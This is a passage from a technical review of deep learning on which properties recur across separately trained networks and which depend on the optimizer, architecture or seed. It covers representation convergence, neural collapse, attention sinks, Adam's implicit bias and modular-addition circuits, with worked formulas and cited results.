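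Progressive sharpening is harder to classify. It appears in many architectures, but the two-weight network shows little of it and very wide networks show less than narrow ones. Until someone explains it, its prevalence is weak evidence of a universal cause, as with the L amino acids.

The laws also differ in strength. The limit on sharpness is hard to avoid when training with full batches and a fixed step size, but a larger step, momentum or a different optimizer is enough to break a conservation law. None of these laws determines what a network learns to represent, since every minimum of the two-weight network computes the same function.

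## What recurs across differently trained networks, and why

Separately trained large networks often resemble one another in their accuracy, their outputs, their representations and the order in which they learn. This happens even though large networks, unlike the two-weight network, have many minima that fit the training examples equally well but treat new inputs differently. The loss surface can explain only part of this resemblance, because the networks usually share data and an objective as well.

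### Different designs, similar results

A convolutional network slides the same small filters over every part of a picture, while a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and can combine information from any of them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reported that transformers needed about a quarter to half as much computing power as convolutional networks to reach the same performance.

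Later work closed this gap. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented redesigned convolutional networks that matched or outperformed transformers of similar size. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a very large set of labelled images for between 400 and 110,000 processor-hours. After further training on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, these networks matched the published results of transformers trained with comparable computing power. The best classified 90.4% of the images correctly.

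Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two networks work alike. Two networks that each classify 90% of images correctly could still disagree on 20% of them.

Diffusion models allow a stricter comparison. They turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step, so researchers can give two models the same noise and compare the pictures. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) did this for seven models trained on CIFAR-10, which differed in architecture and, in some cases, training loss. Even the least similar pair scored 0.7 on one measure of agreement and 0.68 on another, where 1 is complete agreement. Simon and colleagues note that transformers and convolutional designs produced nearly identical images.

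The objective explains some of this agreement. A diffusion model learns to estimate a clean picture from a noisy one, and the best estimate is usually the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced it. Training therefore pushed all seven models towards the same answer. But a model that learned the exact best answer for a finite training set would only reproduce its training pictures, whereas these models agreed on new ones, so they must have departed from the exact answer in similar ways. Simon and colleagues offer the partial explanation that the different designs share a bias towards local patterns.

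### How to compare two representations

Researchers cannot compare two networks' activations number by number, because the networks may have different widths and nothing fixes the order of their units. They can instead ask whether both networks treat the same inputs as similar. One way to do this is mutual k-nearest neighbours, or mKNN:

1. Give both networks the same n inputs and record each network's activations.
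2. For each input, find the k others whose activations are closest to its own, separately in each network.
3. Count how many of these neighbours the two networks have in common, and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all the inputs.

If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the neighbours of input i in networks A and B, then

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Suppose, for illustration, that each network has a single activation, there are four inputs, and k is 1.

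| Input | Activation in A | Nearest in A | Activation in B | Nearest in B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | Dog | 0 | Dog | Yes |
| Dog | 1 | Cat | 2 | Horse | No |
| Horse | 3 | Dog | 3 | Dog | Yes |
| Bus | 7 | Horse | 10 | Horse | Yes |

The score is 3/4. The bus counts as a match although it lies 4 units from the horse in one network and 7 in the other, because mKNN uses distances only to find the neighbours. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 1/3 here but only about 1% with 1,024 inputs and k = 10.

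In 2024 Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and captions of those pictures to language models, then compared the models' representations. The better a language model performed, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models, especially the larger ones. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

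### Whether similarity grows with scale

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Larger networks are wider, and many measures give wide networks a high score even when their activations are unrelated. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the inputs at once, this false similarity grows with the ratio of width to the number of inputs. Larger networks also have more layers. Researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so two 12-layer networks have 144 chances of a good match and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

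Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures. They then searched all the pairs of layers for the best match, just as before, and repeated this many times. If s₀ is a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

(s − s₀)/(1 − s₀),

or zero if s is below s₀. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 would become 0.125.

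They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each measure, they calculated how closely similarity followed the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities among all inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The two whole layouts, after aligning them | 0.89 | 0.39 |
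| mKNN | Which inputs are neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Similarities among neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The correction removed much of the trend in the global measures, leaving a correlation of 0.45, but almost none of the trend in the local ones. In another test, the distances between neighbours did not match across networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge only on which inputs are close to which. They regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, because networks whose whole layouts matched would also have the same neighbours.

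*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changed two things at once. The global measures differed from the local one in scale, and they also used how strongly inputs were related, not just which ones were. The paper's global counterpart to mKNN connects all the inputs with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two networks share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with model size, and its rank correlation with mKNN across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

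This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems, because the two measures were bound to be related. The link from an input to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree, so at least half of the tree's links are local.

The second part of the reply is more convincing. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight of

e^(−|ln(d_A/d_B)|/τ),

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. With τ = 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for only 0.39. At that setting, the local score kept 39.2% of its original value and the global score 34.9%. With τ = 0.01 they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. Scores had to fall as the test became stricter, but the tendency of larger models to agree more also faded, at both scales. Capable networks thus seem to agree increasingly on which inputs are alike, but much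 less on how alike they are.

Both studies used the same models, which came from three families of language models and a few kinds of vision model. Some of the vision models were versions of CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, and this training built in some resemblance to language models. The 204 pairs are not independent cases, just as the mammals with seven neck vertebrae are not.

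### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a more exact regularity, which appears in networks trained to sort inputs into classes. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) described it in networks that continued training after they had stopped making errors on the training examples. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists its four properties:

- The last layer's activations become almost the same for all the examples in a class.
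- The averages of the classes, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- The final weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest average.

We can calculate the angle between classes. Let m₁ to m_C be the directions of the C class averages, each of length 1. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

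C + Σ mᵢ·mⱼ ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the C(C − 1) ordered pairs of different classes. The average cosine between two classes is therefore at least −1/(C − 1). In neural collapse every pair reaches this limit, so no other arrangement could spread the classes further apart on average. The angle is 120° for three classes, 109.5° for four and 96.4° for ten. The arrangement is called a simplex, and it needs at least C − 1 activations. A language model choosing among 50,000 words would need 49,999, far more than most have, so it cannot form a perfect one.

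*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) explains the simplex by the shape of the loss surface. It analyses a simplified model that assumes the earlier layers can give the last layer's activations any values. With cross-entropy and weight decay, the only global minima of this model are simplexes. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss curves downwards in some direction, so the model has no poor local minima.

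*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found in about 3,900 training runs that neural collapse depends on the optimizer, although the above suggests that any reasonable optimizer would produce it. The paper compares two ways of applying weight decay. Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling each weight's step, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately. In one network trained on pictures of clothing, three measures of departure from neural collapse fell by these amounts during training.

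| Optimizer | Weight decay | Spread within classes | Departure from a simplex | Mismatch with final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | In the gradient | 99.3% | 63.0% | 75.1% |
| Gradient descent | Separate | 96.3% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| Adam | In the gradient | 99.5% | 63.9% | 79.5% |
| AdamW | Separate | 97.2% | 32.4% | 45.2% |

All four optimizers gathered each class into a tight cluster, but the symmetrical arrangement of the clusters depended much more on the optimizer.

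Zhao and colleagues explain the difference using r, the sum of the final weights over all the classes, which has to approach zero for full neural collapse. Cross-entropy never changes this sum under gradient descent, because whatever it adds to one class's score it takes from the others. Only weight decay changes it. Without momentum, a learning rate of η and a weight decay of λ give

rₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) rₜ.

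If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.005, the sum halves about every 1,400 steps. If λ is zero, the sum keeps its initial value, which is the conservation law for softmax. It could still become negligible if the other weights kept growing. Zhao and colleagues accept that neural collapse might eventually happen without weight decay, but they found that collapse needed it in runs of practical length.

An optimizer that rescales each weight's step can disturb this balance. Suppose the gradients for four classes are −3, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to zero. Sign descent uses only their signs, which add up to 2, so every such step changes the sum of the weights. Weight decay can eventually bring that sum back towards zero if it is part of the gradient. AdamW applies weight decay separately, and Zhao and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of AdamW the sum settles away from zero.

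The loss-surface explanation is therefore incomplete but not wrong. It applies to a loss that includes weight decay, and AdamW does not follow the gradient of that loss.

### Stages of training

Some networks also pass through similar stages as they learn. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such stages by measuring the degeneracy of the loss surface, which is roughly how many ways one can change the weights without changing the loss.

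The local learning coefficient depends on how much of the loss surface near a minimum lies within a small height ε of the bottom. If the volume of that region shrinks in proportion to ε^q, the coefficient is q, and a lower q means greater degeneracy. For a bowl with two weights that curves upwards in every direction, the volume is an area proportional to ε, so q is 1. In the two-weight network, the bottom is a curve and only the width of the low strip around it shrinks, in proportion to √ε, so q is 1/2.

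Hoogland and colleagues estimated this coefficient throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million weights. The estimate changed in five stages, separated by brief plateaus. The model first learned which words often follow which, and then common longer phrases. Over the next two stages it built an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Training with other random seeds produced similar stages. The evidence is suggestive, but the researchers looked for changes in behaviour after they had found the stage boundaries, and not every stage matched a clear change.

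Larger studies have found a similar order without using the loss surface. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained a transformer and two other kinds of language model, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. The models' predictions first followed the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer and longer sequences. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the word probabilities of any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93. Published transformers with up to 12 billion weights went through the same phases.

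van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, also found consistent phases in fifty runs of five sizes of transformer. Two runs of the largest size stood out, and both had sudden jumps in their loss. Similar phases did not make the models interchangeable, since runs that differed only in their seed agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers.

The order probably comes mostly from the text. A network can estimate from a few pages how common a word is, but it needs far more text to learn what follows a particular sequence of four words. However, all these models learned from large collections of mostly English text, so the experiments do not test whether different data would change the order.

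### Structure in the data

Language models represent the months of the year as points arranged in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to how often months appear near each other in text. That frequency depends mainly on how far apart the two months are in the year, so March and April appear near each other about as often as September and October do.

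They prove the result for word embeddings, simple models that give each word a list of numbers based on which words appear near it. Such a model in effect builds a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict, and then keeps the table's strongest patterns. If the entries for the months depend only on the interval between them, these patterns are waves around the year. The coordinates of month i are then proportional to

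√λ₁ cos(2πi/12), √λ₁ sin(2πi/12), √λ₂ cos(4πi/12), √λ₂ sin(4πi/12), …

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the strengths of the waves. The first two coordinates place the months evenly around a circle. Faster waves are weaker and only add ripples. Historical years form an open curve for the same reason, because they do not repeat. The predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings and the internal representations of large language models.

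Karkada and colleagues then deleted all the entries for pairs of months from the table, but the circle remained. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August", and a handful of them was enough to recover the order of the months. Number words, which have no season, could not do this. The circle therefore depends on a pattern shared by much of the vocabulary, which helps explain why models trained on different texts would all learn it.

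This is the best evidence that structure in the data causes a recurring representation, because the theory predicts a particular shape. But the proofs apply to word embeddings, and the deletion was made in their table, not in the training text of a large model. Large models also adjust their representations to context, for instance when "May" could be a month or a verb, and the theory doesn't cover this.

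### A bias from random batches

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that an optimizer can make different networks' representations agree even when other representations would give the same loss. Their proof, which elaborates one first given in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), covers deep linear networks with fixed layers before and after the trained ones. Such a network has infinitely many equally good minima, because the next layer can undo any invertible change to one layer. At most of these minima, two networks have different representations.

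Stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches, does not treat the minima equally. To a first approximation, it minimizes

L + η E‖∇ℓ‖²,

where E‖∇ℓ‖² is the average squared gradient for single examples. If the desired outputs contain random noise, individual examples still pull on the weights when the total gradient is zero, and the extra term favours minima where they pull less.

Suppose the two-weight network is trained with the input plus noise as its target output. At any minimum, where ab = 1, the extra term is proportional to a² + b², which is smallest when a and b are equal. Random batches should therefore move the weights towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1), whereas gradient flow would preserve the initial value of a² − b².

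In the larger linear networks, the extra term allows only one representation, up to rotation and overall scale. Every trained layer of one network therefore matches every trained layer of another, even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive different invertible transformations of the same inputs.

The theorem is exact for the minima of the approximate loss, but it doesn't prove that real training reaches them. Ziyin and Chuang also list conditions that break the agreement, including weight decay, gradient flow, different transformations of the desired outputs, and information that only one network receives. If the shared solution is too sharp, the edge of stability can also prevent training from reaching it. Since engineers commonly use weight decay, this mechanism alone is unlikely to explain the resemblance between large models. Ziyin and Chuang put the CKA score of real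 models at around 0.2, while the theorem gives 1.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can be tested against one another by changing the data or the optimizer while keeping everything else the same.

| Explanation | New data, same optimizer | Same data, new optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss geometry | The property stays if the surface keeps the relevant shape | It stays if the new optimizer minimizes the same loss |
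| Structure in the data | It changes when the relevant statistics change | It stays if the network still learns those statistics |
| Shared objective | It stays if the objective still has the same kind of best solution | It stays if training gets close to that solution |
| Bias from random batches | In the linear model, it stays under invertible changes to the inputs but not under changes to the desired outputs | It can disappear, as it does under gradient flow |

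Neural collapse best fits the first row, which has the condition about minimizing the same loss. The simplex does not depend on what the images show, and changing how the optimizer applies weight decay weakens it. The circle of months fits the second row. Ziyin and Chuang cite an experiment in which models trained on completely unrelated data showed no alignment. That result also favours an explanation that involves the data.

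The effect of a shared objective is the hardest to separate from the effect of shared data, because the best solution usually depends on both. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that several common objectives lead to matching representations at their best solution, if the data are generated in a suitable way. The diffusion models agreed despite some differences in their training losses, but they were all trained on the same pictures. Training them on two separate collections of similar pictures would show how much of the agreement depends on particular examples.

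### Convergence or constraint

Simon and colleagues compare these similarities to convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems evolve similar solutions. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies, although their ancestors looked very different. Biologists attribute this mainly to selection for fast swimming. They would attribute it to a developmental constraint only if other shapes that worked equally well rarely arose.

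The distinction between convergence and constraint also applies to networks. If the months form a circle because a circle captures a useful pattern in the text, the resemblance between models is closer to convergence. The effect of random batches in linear networks is more like a developmental bias, because all the minima perform equally well but training favours a few of them. To find a constraint of this kind in large networks, researchers would need to show that other representations could perform just as well but that training rarely reaches them.

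## What depends on the optimizer, the architecture and the random seed

Two networks can fit the same training data equally well and still differ because of how they were trained. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) distinguish the functions an architecture can represent from the smaller set that training can reach, which depends partly on the optimizer. This limit on what training can reach is close to the 1985 idea of a developmental constraint.

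### Two ways to separate the same data

Suppose a classifier has two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), and labels an input x positive if w·x is above zero. It has two training examples, (2, 1), which is positive, and (−2, −1), which is negative. Reversing the signs of the negative example turns it into (2, 1) as well, so both examples have the same loss,

L = log(1 + e^(−w·z)), with z = (2, 1).

This loss has no minimum. It keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, so the solution is the direction in which they grow.

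The gradient is always proportional to (2, 1), so gradient descent from zero moves the weights in that direction. Adam scales each weight's step, which cancels the factor of two, so its weights move along (1, 1). Both classifiers get the training examples right, but they classify a new input such as (1, −1.5) differently, because weights of (2, 1) give it a score of 0.5 and weights of (1, 1) give it −0.5.

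The margin of a classifier is its lowest score on the training examples, after reversing the sign of the scores for negative examples, divided by the size of its weights. There is more than one way to measure that size.

| Direction of the weights | Margin, using ordinary length | Margin, using the largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), from gradient descent | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1), from Adam | 2.12 | 3 |

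When a linear classifier can separate the data, Adam and gradient descent maximize different margins. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam maximizes the margin measured relative to the classifier's largest absolute weight, given full batches, suitably shrinking learning rates and some mild conditions. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent maximizes the margin measured relative to the ordinary length of the weight vector.

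Their proof leaves out a small number, ε, that Adam adds to its divisors to avoid dividing by zero. Without the running averages, Adam's step for a weight with gradient g is

η g / (|g| + ε).

Adam's update is nearly sign descent while the gradient g is much larger than ε. Once g is much smaller than ε, the update is nearly ηg/ε, which is gradient descent with a large learning rate. On separable data the gradient shrinks towards zero, so Adam must eventually turn into gradient descent. Consistent with this, an earlier proof that kept ε found that Adam and gradient descent end at the same solution.

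*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) reconciles the two results by working out how long each phase lasts. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, Adam's steps start to behave differently after a time that grows only as the square of log(1/ε). The classifier takes far longer to approach the other solution, a time that grows as a power of 1/ε. This is because its weight vector is already long when the steps change, so turning it takes a lot of movement, and the gradients are tiny.

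In the two-example problem, with a fixed learning rate of 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, a common value, this simplified Adam starts to behave differently after about 7,000 steps, when the loss is about five billionths. Getting halfway from (1, 1) to (2, 1), where the ratio between the weights is 1.5, would take about 7 × 10¹⁵ steps, so in practice Adam keeps its own bias.

That bias also depends on the batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, given one example at a time, converges to the same solution as gradient descent. Signum, a form of sign descent with momentum, converges to the maximum ℓ∞-margin solution at any batch size. A claim about Adam's bias therefore has to specify the batch size and the data.

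### Rank and forgetting

Unlike Adam, Shampoo partly accounts for how changing one weight alters the gradient of another. Pascanu and colleagues argue that an optimizer without this information tends to overshoot, because it moves every weight that could reduce the loss and then has to correct the result. They expected this extra movement to spread a network's representation over more dimensions than the task needs.

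A common measure of how many dimensions a representation uses is its effective rank,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total variation. Four equal directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

To test the idea, Pascanu and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer in sequence on three versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each version had its pixels in a different order. They compared three optimizers, SGD (stochastic gradient descent), AdamW and Shampoo, tuning each separately and repeating the experiment with ten seeds. For each seed, all three optimizers started from the same weights.

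Shampoo had the best average accuracy on the three tasks at the end of training. Its representations also had a lower effective rank, as expected. The researchers stopped training on each task according to its test error, so they attribute Shampoo's advantage to less forgetting of the earlier tasks.

In another test, a network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, it also forgot but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

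This is good evidence that the optimizer affects forgetting in small networks, because the starting weights were identical and the optimizers were tuned separately. The evidence for a link to rank is weaker, since the experiments did not vary rank alone. Pascanu and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that Shampoo's more precise steps might protect old knowledge. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

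An optimizer's effect can also depend on the objective. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), small transformers learned closely related tasks, each of which was to skip round a cycle by a different amount. They learned shared representations for these tasks with SGD, but apparently not with Muon, Adam or AdamW. The paper suggests that Muon brings all the attention heads into use at once, so different heads end up learning related tasks. But with cross-entropy instead of squared error, SGD did not produce shared representations either.

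### Activations that favour single coordinates

In many trained transformers, a few coordinates of the representation hold activations far larger than the rest. Engineers dislike these outliers because they make it harder to store activations with few digits. A standard measure of outliers is excess kurtosis, which for values with an average of zero is

E[x⁴] / (E[x²])² − 3.

*S2D* (2026), which reviews the evidence, reports that the excess kurtosis of activations, a measure of how heavy the tails of their distribution are, rises above 100 in models trained with Adam and stays much lower with SGD. Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution. If 999 activations have a size of 1 and one has a size of 30, it is about 222.

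The outliers line up with single coordinates because Adam scales each coordinate's update separately. Gradient descent takes the same step if we rotate the coordinates, because the gradient rotates with them. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient component, so its step can change. For example, with a learning rate of 1, a gradient of (5, 0) gives a step of (−1, 0). Rotating the coordinates by 45° changes the gradient to about (3.5, 3.5) and the step to (−1, −1), which is 1.4 times as long. Adam behaves similarly, so the choice of coordinates affects what the network learns.

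*From Attention to Activation* (2024) tests this explanation with an optimizer called OrthoAdam. It rotates the gradient g by a fixed matrix Q, applies Adam's rule there, and rotates the result back:

Δw = −η Qᵀ Adam(Qg).

The outliers almost disappeared. S2D reports that removing them by rotation did not reduce performance. This is strong evidence for an optimizer effect, because the rotation leaves the data, the architecture and the loss surface unchanged.

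The size of outliers also depends on the architecture. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that Adam always produced larger outliers than SGD in a simple network trained on CIFAR-10. Learning speed could not explain the difference, because SGD learned as fast as Adam. But normalization layers increased the outliers under either optimizer. Shampoo and SOAP, which also adjust weights jointly, were less prone to outliers than Adam. According to S2D, the directions of the large activations carry meaning, and only their extreme size is mostly a by-product of the optimizer.

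### Attention sinks

An attention layer first gives every available word j, up to and including word i, a score sᵢⱼ for its relevance to word i. The softmax then turns the scores into weights:

aᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sᵢₖ).

These weights are all positive and add up to one, so the layer must always draw on something. If no earlier word is useful, the layer can put nearly all the weight on a word that contributes little, usually the first word in the text. Researchers call such a word an attention sink. With ten words available, the first must score about 6.8 higher than each of the others to get 99% of the weight.

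*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink in a task where the network must respond only at a trigger. In tests on 1,000 examples, a one-layer softmax network put almost all its attention on the first position everywhere except at the trigger. A second network with the same settings but ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, was about as accurate and had no sink.

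The same change works in much larger models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) compared billion-parameter language models that used softmax with ones that used a sigmoid function, which scores each word without forcing the attention weights to add up to one. The measure of attention sinks was 45.11% with softmax and 2.46% with sigmoid. Comparisons in the same study found similar losses with and without normalization. Sinks returned when the sigmoid weights had to add up to one, but one other way of computing attention produced no sinks even with that rule, so the rule alone does not guarantee them.

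*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) proposes that the first word becomes the sink because it can attend only to itself, while later words average information from several words. The average of ten independent values with equal variance has only a tenth of that variance, so the first word stands out. In this account, its unusually high variance activates a few neurons very strongly, and these large activations produce the sink. The billion-weight models with sigmoid attention had no such massive activations. Softmax and Adam may therefore both contribute to some of the large activations in transformers, and an experiment that changed only one of them could miss the effect of the other.

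The sum-to-one rule is simple arithmetic, but it applies only to networks whose designers chose it. The limit on insect size is conditional in the same way. Earlier studies found that softmax attention generally trains more stably and performs better than unnormalized attention, which gives engineers a reason to keep it. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* therefore proposes normalizing the output of each attention head instead of removing the softmax.

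### The clock and the pizza

Small networks can learn different methods for the same arithmetic. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two methods that networks use for modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock (with twelve hours, 9 + 5 is 2).

Both methods place each number a on a circle at (cos ωa, sin ωa), where ω = 2πk/p, p is the number at which counting starts again, and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. The clock method adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, as in

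cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb.

The pizza method takes the average of the two points, which is

cos(ω(a − b)/2) × (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

The average of two numbers on a clock face lies inside the circle, on the line through the centre and the point halfway between the two numbers. Doubling its angle gives their sum. For example, the average of 2 and 4 points to 3, and doubling that angle gives 6.

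*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the score that each method assigns to a possible answer c:

- Clock: cos ω(a + b − c)
- Pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos ω(a + b − c)

The extra factor is a weakness of the pizza method. If the numbers are 3 and 9, the average of their positions is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. A network that uses this method needs other frequencies to answer the question.

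Architecture affects which method is easier to learn. The clock method needs multiplication, which ordinary attention can do because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. The pizza method needs only absolute values, each of which two ReLU units can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Small transformers with constant attention weights learn the pizza method.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues instead that both methods carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In a pizza network that adds numbers modulo 59, neurons with a frequency of 15 respond to numbers about 59/15, or 3.93,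 apart. Their responses therefore roughly indicate the remainder after division by 4, and neurons with other frequencies narrow down the answer.

The two accounts are compatible. The clock and pizza methods really do differ, since they give different scores to the same question, but a description that ignores those scores can cover both. Whether the algorithm depends on the architecture therefore varies with how detailed the description is.

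### A change to one weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how much a tiny change at the start can alter a trained network. They trained a 20-layer convolutional network with skip connections on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen moment, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then received the same batches in the same order, with the same random changes to the images. Without the weight change, the copies stayed identical, so any difference at the end came from that change.

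At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale was enough to make the copies diverge, and so was changing a single weight. The same changes had much less effect after about 125 of the 25,000 training steps. By the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale made a measurable difference.

To measure the divergence, Kwok and colleagues moved in a straight line from one copy's final weights, w, to the other's, w′, and recorded how far the loss rose above the line between the two ends. This is the loss barrier:

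B = max over α of [L(αw + (1 − α)w′) − αL(w) − (1 − α)L(w′)].

Two networks can compute the same function even when a loss barrier separates them. This is true of the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the two-weight network, where the loss is 0.5 halfway between them. Reordering the units of a larger network can also create a barrier without changing its function. Kwok and colleagues therefore looked for an order that matched the two copies more closely, but this did not lower the barriers. A better search might find an order that does. However, the copies also had different representations, and these differed more when the changes were earlier and larger. Together, these results make it likely that the copies had learned partly different functions.

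All the networks classified 88 to 90% of test images correctly. The initial weights affected which solution a network reached much more than how accurate that solution was. The edges of a crocodile's head scales vary in a similar way.

Sensitivity to the initial weights also depends on the training setup. Larger batches, a slower increase in the learning rate at the start, and a wider, shallower network all reduced it, while Adam and weight decay increased it. No tested combination removed it. Networks that had already learned one task were much more stable when they learned another, but some language models became less stable after longer initial training. The results for networks trained from scratch are averages of only three runs.

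### Crossing the factors

The direct way to find out what causes a property is to train every architecture with every optimizer and several seeds. Gowda and Mittal (2026) did this with small networks in *Representations Have Trajectories*, varying the architecture, depth, activation function, optimizer and task complexity across 4,084 runs. In 27% of the runs, the representation was stuck in effectively one dimension.

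They used logistic regression to estimate how each factor affected a network's odds of reaching a low training loss:

log(odds) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ.

Here xⱼ records a choice, such as whether the network has skip connections, and βⱼ measures its effect when the other choices stay the same. Skip connections multiplied the odds of success by about 5.5. Using SGD with momentum instead of Adam multiplied them by about 0.006.

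Gowda and Mittal also ran a grid of 2,268 configurations with three seeds each. With the three seeds, 41.8%, 41.2% and 42.5% of networks collapsed, so the overall rate hardly depended on the seed. This is compatible with the butterfly effect, because individual runs can still differ between seeds.

The very low odds for SGD may partly reflect its learning rate, because the regression has no term for it. The same rate produces different step sizes in different optimizers. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of 0.01, gradient descent moves a weight by 0.00001 and sign descent moves it by 0.001. An optimizer with an unsuitable rate may appear to have a harmful bias when it simply hasn't moved the weights far enough. Researchers should therefore tune the rate separately for each optimizer, as Pascanu and colleagues did.

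Statistical significance is also a poor guide to which factors matter. *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (Skriloff, 2026) adapted a model from evolutionary biology to networks that alternate between two tasks. In 9,720 runs, disagreement between the tasks explained about 50% of the variation in how much a network forgot. The learning rate explained 22% and the time between switches 13%. The number of different weight settings that solve a task explained less than 0.1%, although its effect was statistically significant and the corresponding quantity matters in the biological model. These percentages depend on the values tested, and the learning rate would probably have explained more if its range had been wider.

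Optimizers also learn at different speeds, so comparing them after the same number of steps can confuse speed with bias. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) avoids this in a simplified classification problem by comparing optimizers at the same loss. Muon has a larger margin than Adam at every loss level. It also has a larger margin than gradient descent, but the proof covers only losses above a certain threshold. A comparison at one loss level therefore may not hold at another.

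Sometimes one can describe the same change as a change of architecture or of optimizer. Suppose we replace a positive weight θ with φ² and train φ by gradient flow. The chain rule gives

dθ/dt = −4θ dL/dθ.

We could get the same path by keeping θ and using an optimizer that multiplies its gradient by 4θ. In either case a weight near zero hardly moves, which favours solutions with many weights close to zero. Pascanu and colleagues give a more general version of this example. An experiment can show that such a change has an effect, but whether we attribute the effect to the architecture or the optimizer is partly a convention.

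### Whether an effect appears, and where

An optimizer may leave a phenomenon in place but change the conditions under which it appears. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, found an example by training networks without adjusting their weights independently. They adjusted a shorter list of d numbers, z, and a fixed random matrix A turned these into changes to all the weights:

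w = w₀ + Az.

As d increases, the fraction of training runs that reach a low loss rises sharply from near zero to near one.

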